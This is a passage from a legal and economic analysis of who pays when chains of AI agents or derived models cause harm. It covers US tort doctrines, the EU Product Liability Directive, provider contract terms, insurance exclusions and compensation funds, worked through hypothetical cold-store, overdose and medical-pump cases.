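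The rule fits a version of Case A in which the agents of Y and Z each sent the cold store a wrong temperature, only one command took effect, and the store's computer has overwritten the record. If the customers prove that both firms were careless, and sue both, each firm must show that the command that took effect was not its own. The rule does not apply if only Y was careless, and it is not needed if the loss required both commands, because each command is then a factual cause under the ordinary test.

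In Case B, the patient could use *Summers* against the lab and the software firm if both had trained on careless dosing data and nobody could tell whose data caused the error. Showing that one of them must be to blame would not be enough. The rule is least useful in Case C. If the library could have come from any of a dozen coding agents, the injured person would have to sue all twelve developers and prove that each was careless.

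An exception in English law goes further by allowing careless defendants to be held liable for materially increasing the risk of harm. The House of Lords created it in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), where workers had developed a cancer after several employers carelessly exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could prove whose fibres were responsible. English judges have since kept the exception narrow, mostly to that one disease, so the owners of the stock in Case A could not count on it.

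### Paying by market share

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved many more possible culprits. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made it, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. *Summers* did not fit, because most of the possible culprits were not in court. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue makers that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its own share unless it proved it could not have made the pills.

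Under market-share liability, a maker with 20% of the market would pay $200,000 of a $1,000,000 loss. Over many similar cases, each company should pay for roughly the harm it caused. Many states have refused to adopt the rule, and courts that accept it usually require the products to be practically identical.

This last condition is a serious problem for Case C because coding agents do not all make the same mistakes. If an injured person sought damages from each developer according to its share of the coding-agent market when the library appeared, a developer whose agent almost always checks sensor readings would pay at the same rate as one whose agent seldom does. The library's author might also have been a person rather than a coding agent.

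*Sindell* will rarely be much use in AI cases because different developers' models are not identical. Anyone can run identical copies of an open-weight model, but those copies all come from one original developer, which the claimant can identify without using market shares. *Sindell* also adds nothing in Cases A and B if the claimant already knows every firm in the chain.

### Inferring a defect from the accident

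A claimant sometimes does not need to find the faulty part. Under the Restatement's product liability rules, a jury may infer that a product was defective when sold if a defect ordinarily causes that kind of accident and other causes do not fully explain it. For example, if a new car's brakes fail on the drive home, the owner need not identify the broken component.

The inference works best against the firm that sold the finished product. In Case C, a person injured by the pump could use it against the pump's manufacturer without knowing that the library existed. Two years of use would normally weaken the inference because machines wear out. Software does not, but the manufacturer could point to later updates, poor maintenance or a sensor that somebody else had replaced.

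A sound dosing model should never recommend ten times the right dose, so in Case B the inference would help against the distilling firm. It is harder to draw against the lab, because another firm's training may explain the error, and in Case A, because it may be that no single agent malfunctioned. An inference of carelessness has the same problems.

### The EU's disclosure duties and presumptions

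The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses the problem of proof more directly than American law does. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could matter a great deal if the evidence is several million lines of logs.

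The court must presume that the product was defective in three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. A broader rule applies when the claimant finds it excessively difficult to prove her case despite the disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. She then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

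The broader rule may matter most in countries with a high standard of proof. A German judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, so a claim with a 51% chance of being right would ordinarily fail. The Directive does not give a percentage for "likely", and national courts may interpret the word differently.

In Case B, the patient should be able to establish her claim against the distilling firm without the research on model inheritance, because a tenfold overdose looks like an obvious malfunction and poisoning is a typical result. Her claim against the lab is again harder to establish. She has to make it plausible that the lab's own model was defective, and her best evidence would be that all three models give the same wrong answer. If she has that evidence, she can ask for the lab's test results, and the lab risks a presumption against it if it withholds them.

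The disclosure duty applies only to defendants, so a patient who sues only the distilling firm cannot use it to get the lab's records, although other national rules may help. American claimants can usually demand documents from companies they have not sued. A court also cannot order a firm to disclose logs it never kept, which is another argument for requiring firms to keep them.

These rules probably do not help the customers in Case A, because the Directive is unlikely to cover their stock. In Case C, the person injured by the pump could rely on the presumptions against its manufacturer and would not have to identify the library, the agent that copied it or the agent that wrote it. To recover the money from the library's supplier, the manufacturer would itself have to trace the fault.

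## Who can prevent the harm and who can pay for it

Even if the pump's manufacturer traces the fault to the library, the library's supplier may have no money. Yet the supplier may have been able to prevent the injury more cheaply than anyone else, by adding a line of code that rejects impossible sensor readings. Economists who study accidents want the law to put the cost on a firm that could have prevented the harm cheaply, but the victim needs a firm that can pay, and in a long chain these may be different firms.

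### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident costs should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. That party can then compare the cost of a precaution with the cost of the accidents it would prevent, so a court doesn't have to decide which precautions are worthwhile.

Several writers think the AI developer is usually the party that can prevent the harm and pay for it. Haykel (2025) points out in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that developers control a system's design, training data and safety protocols, while users typically lack technical expertise. Developers can also spread the cost of safety through their prices, according to an article in Lawfare. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue also asks whether a party would change its behaviour if it had to pay. He thinks consumers would not, partly because of cognitive biases,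 so he would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI, regardless of fault.

These arguments mostly compare developers with users, so they don't help much in Case B, where the lab, the software firm and the distilling firm all developed something. A maximum-dose check might cost the clinic $1,000, and better safety training might cost the lab $500,000. The clinic looks like the cheapest avoider if it is the only one using a descendant of the lab's model, but if 1,000 clinics do, their checks would cost $1 million in total, twice as much as the lab's training.

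Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, break Calabresi's test into parts, including who can reduce the risk most cheaply, who can cut back the risky activity most cheaply, and who can best bear the loss. In Case B, the software firm might be best placed to reduce the risk and the lab best placed to bear the loss. Using a model with one injurer and one victim, they show that splitting a loss between two careful parties can sometimes work better than putting it all on one.

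### When a firm bears only part of the loss

The test is harder to apply when several firms must each take care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any party that bears none of the loss will invest too little in preventing it. But making each firm bear only a share of the loss can also lead it to invest too little.

Suppose a lab's model has a 10% chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss, and a $60,000 fix would cut the chance to 2%. The expected loss falls from $100,000 to $20,000, so the fix saves $80,000 and is worth making. Under strict liability, a lab that bears the whole loss makes the fix. If the lab splits the loss equally with someone who modified the model, the fix saves the lab only $40,000, less than the fix costs, so the lab doesn't make it.

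Joint and several liability does not solve this problem. A lab that pays the victim in full can recover half from the modifier, so it still bears only half. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) confirms that under strict liability, firms take the same care under joint and several liability as under several liability if every firm can pay. It also describes a proposal to charge each firm for all the harm its own choice adds. The lab would then have to take the full $80,000 into account, but the firms' combined payments could exceed the victim's loss.

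The firms could also bargain over the cost of the fix. It saves the modifier $40,000 too, so both would gain if each paid $30,000. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that negotiates access fees with several competing firms. The provider may still invest too little in safety, because its fees do not capture all the benefit. Making the provider liable leads to a similar outcome in the model, which suggests that the legal rule matters less when firms can adjust their prices. The model covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes. It also fits open weights poorly, because the lab charges no fee and may have no contact with the modifier.

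Negligence law gives the lab a reason to make the fix. The fix costs less than it saves, so a court applying Learned Hand's test would find the lab careless for skipping it. If the modifier was careful, the lab would then bear the whole loss, an expected $100,000. If the lab spends $60,000 on the fix, it owes nothing.

The lab can't count on the modifier to be careless too and share the bill. Suppose the modifier could run a $5,000 test, and skipping it would add one percentage point to the risk. If both firms are careless, each expects to pay half of $110,000, or $55,000, and the lab is better off without the fix. But the modifier can avoid its $55,000 by spending $5,000 on the test. The lab would then face the $100,000 alone, so it makes the fix. Kornhauser and Revesz prove a general version of this result for joint and several liability, provided that courts set the right standard of care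 and every firm can pay.

Negligence still leaves the remaining 2% risk with the victim. In *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, Guttel, Procaccia and Winter propose that careless firms share the loss, and that if no firm was careless, every firm that caused the harm shares it. Under this rule, the lab would spend $60,000 on the fix and bear half of the remaining $20,000 expected loss. Its total of $70,000 is less than the $100,000 it would expect to pay as the only careless firm. The firms would compensate victims whether or not anyone was careless, but courts would again have to decide who was careless, which strict liability was supposed to avoid.

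Sharing a loss can make firms take too much care as well as too little. Guttel and his co-authors imagine two factories on a lake, where pollution does damage worth 10 and a filter costs 6. If one filter is enough to save the lake, neither factory will spend 6 to avoid its half of the damage, which is 5. If the lake needs both filters, prevention costs 12, which is more than the damage. But a factory that expects its neighbour to install a filter will install one too, because it would otherwise owe the full 10.

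AI chains can have either structure. In Case B, either the lab's refusals or the clinic's dose check could stop an overdose, so each firm may leave the job to the other. In Case A, every handover has to preserve the instruction to keep food frozen, so one firm's care is wasted if another firm drops the instruction.

### When one firm cannot pay

Suppose a court again splits the fault in Case A 50%, 30% and 20% among X, Y and Z, but this time Y is insolvent. The customers have lost $1,000,000.

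| Rule | X bears | Z bears | Customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with Y's share spread in proportion to fault | About $714,000 | About $286,000 | Nothing |
| Joint and several liability, where X pays first and can recover only Z's own share | $800,000 | $200,000 | Nothing |

When a court spreads Y's share between X and Z, X bears 50/70 of the loss and Z bears 20/70. If the court doesn't spread it, the result depends on whom the customers pursue. If they collected from Z first, Z could recover $500,000 from X and would bear the other $500,000, although it was only 20% at fault.

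Making other firms cover Y's share can bankrupt one of them. If Z has $250,000, it can pay the $200,000 it owes under several liability, but not the $286,000 it owes under joint and several liability. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect. A firm that expects to lose everything has less reason to spend money on safety, so joint and several liability can make a barely solvent firm less careful while making a rich one more careful. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither rule is always better when some firms cannot pay.

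Victims can also recover less, or nothing, if they were partly at fault. Suppose the warehouse operator owns the stock, and a jury finds it 10% at fault for letting the agents run unsupervised. By Haykel's count, the operator would recover nothing in four states and the District of Columbia. Most of the other states reduce damages in proportion to the claimant's fault, but 33 states bar the claim once the claimant's share reaches 50% or 51%.

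Jurors who blame an AI system may shift that blame to the victim or the user once they learn that an AI cannot legally bear fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, 36% of 199 mock jurors assigned some fault to the AI, then were told this rule and asked to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the affected responses, depending on how the researchers measured it. That range is too wide to predict a verdict, but the shift gives defendants a reason to talk about what the user did wrong.

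### What model providers' contracts do

Firms can decide in advance who will bear a loss, and the large model providers mostly leave it with their customers. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic defends customers against claims that their authorised use of its services infringes intellectual property. For most other losses, a customer can recover no more than the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. Customers must cover claims against Anthropic over the data they supply or their breaches of its usage rules.

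A May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar cap, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It also requires customers to cover outsiders' claims related to applications they build with OpenAI's models, and the cap does not apply to that duty.

Suppose the software firm in Case B had built its dosing tool on OpenAI's servers and paid OpenAI $40,000 in the past year. If the patient won $1,000,000 from OpenAI, the software firm could owe OpenAI the whole amount. If she won it from the software firm because the underlying model was faulty, the firm could probably recover only $40,000 from OpenAI. In either case, OpenAI, which can retrain the model, would bear almost none of the loss unless customers were willing to pay more for a safer model.

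OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for supervising its agents and for what the agents do on their behalf, including purchases. If Alice's class-booking agent came from OpenAI, these terms would make her responsible for the break-in it carried out while she slept. The terms also say that the services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

Chains of agents weaken even the protection for intellectual property claims. Both companies exclude claims from combining their services with other firms' products, which an orchestrating agent does when it calls another firm's subagent.

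None of this binds the patient, who has signed nothing. Standard terms are also limited evidence of who pays, because large customers may negotiate better ones. The ARCH Act would ban forced arbitration and void clauses that make customers reimburse a frontier developer, according to Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Both companies' terms require arbitration. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill that Haykel describes, would instead limit developers' liability. Developers that published enough documentation would be immune when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, used their AI and it made an error. Haykel suggests a narrower immunity that applies only to claims by a developer's contract partners, so that injured outsiders could still sue.

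### Insurers' exclusions

A small firm that agrees by contract to bear a loss usually needs insurance to pay for it. Many policies neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks is of this kind. She also reports a survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

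Insurers have started to remove this cover. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, published six forms that exclude generative AI. Carrier Management (2026) describes one that excludes bodily injury and property damage, so it could apply to both the patient's overdose and the ruined stock. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that an insurance marketplace found 4,078 state filings of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force.

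A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show how many policies contain it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, expects insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly. But Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that how widely they are adopted may not be clear until customers renew their policies.

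Rosanes found no replacement among "admitted" products, meaning those from state-licensed insurers. Some specialist cover exists elsewhere. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. That policy might not cover the loss in Case A if every agent performed as expected and only the combination of agents caused the loss.

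Insurance exclusions could make insolvency more common. If Y had a policy that paid its $300,000 share, the customers would recover everything under all three rules in the table, and X and Z would pay only their own shares.

### Compulsory insurance and funds

A legislature could require Y to hold such a policy before other firms' agents could use its subagent, much as *Delegation Rights* suggests for high-risk providers. An insurer might also charge less for an agent that keeps good records or asks for approval. But insurers need data on past losses to set a price, and if nobody sells the insurance, requiring it would ban small firms.

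A compensation fund could pay victims even if no one can identify the responsible firm. Haykel reports that the US vaccine injury programme has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), about 60% of the programme's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI harm would help a patient who cannot show which of three models introduced an error.

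A fund can weaken the incentive to prevent harm, since firms pay the same contribution however careful they are. If the fund is voluntary, safer firms also have a reason to leave. Suppose one developer causes $10,000 of expected harm a year and another causes $90,000, and each pays the average of $50,000. The safer developer will leave, and the fund will have to charge the other one $90,000.

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund deals with the incentive problem by paying victims when the polluter cannot or will not, and trying to recover the money from the polluter afterwards. In Case A, a similar fund could pay the customers the missing $300,000 and claim whatever was left of Y's assets. Haykel suggests starting with pilot schemes in narrow areas where losses are easier to define, such as unauthorised payments by financial agents.

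*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* also proposes a rule based on the US law for cleaning up polluted sites. Each contributing firm would be liable for its share unless it proved otherwise. The victim would have less to prove, but a bankrupt firm's share would still go unpaid unless a fund covered it.

### Open weights and anonymous modifiers

Suppose an anonymous account publishes a fine-tuned version of the lab's open model, a clinic downloads it, and a patient loses $1,000,000. Some states let a jury assign fault to a person who is not in court. If the jury assigns 60% to the anonymous modifier, 30% to the clinic and 10% to the lab, the patient receives $400,000 under several liability. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from either the clinic or the lab. In a state that requires more than 50% fault for joint and several liability, she again receives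 $400,000, because only the anonymous modifier is above the threshold.

Calabresi's test favours putting much of the missing share on the clinic. The clinic chose a model from someone it could not identify, and it could have tested the model or picked another. It could also have bought insurance, if an insurer would cover the risk. The case against the lab depends on whether a $60,000 fix made before release would have survived fine-tuning. If so, the lab could have protected the users of every version, including those published anonymously. If not, making the lab pay would mainly discourage it from publishing weights.

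The website that hosts the model might be able to prevent the problem more cheaply than either of them. It could require people who publish medical models to verify their identities, or at least label the models whose makers it cannot identify. Modifiers who wanted to stay anonymous could move to another site, though clinics might then be more suspicious of their models.

Open weights also make a fund harder to finance. Unlike a vaccine, a free download has no price to tax. A levy would probably have to fall on companies that sell products built on open models or rent out the computers that run them.

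### The missing numbers

Much of this dispute is about facts that researchers could measure. They could take a known fault, have the lab, the modifier and the deployer each correct it separately, and record what each correction cost and how many harmful answers remained. If the lab's correction still worked in most of 100 models derived from the original and cost less than 100 separate tests, that would be strong evidence for holding the original developer liable. If ordinary fine-tuning usually erased the correction, the case for holding modifiers liable would be stronger.

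Haykel wants a federal incident-reporting programme, partly so that insurers and funds can estimate losses. To help with chains of agents, each report would also need to record which firm introduced the fault, which firms could have caught it, and how much the victim collected from each. If the firms at fault nearly always paid, joint and several liability and compensation funds would matter much less. Regulators could also ask insurers how many policies now exclude AI and how many claims they have refused, and ask model providers how often customers have had to reimburse them, which is not stated in the published contracts.

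Differences between states might provide further evidence. Guttel and his co-authors count nearly 40 states that have changed their rules on harm with several causes, mostly by limiting joint and several liability. Researchers may find that these changes have little effect on the safety of AI products, since most developers sell the same product in every state. They should more easily see whether victims of similar accidents collect less in states where each firm owes only its own share.
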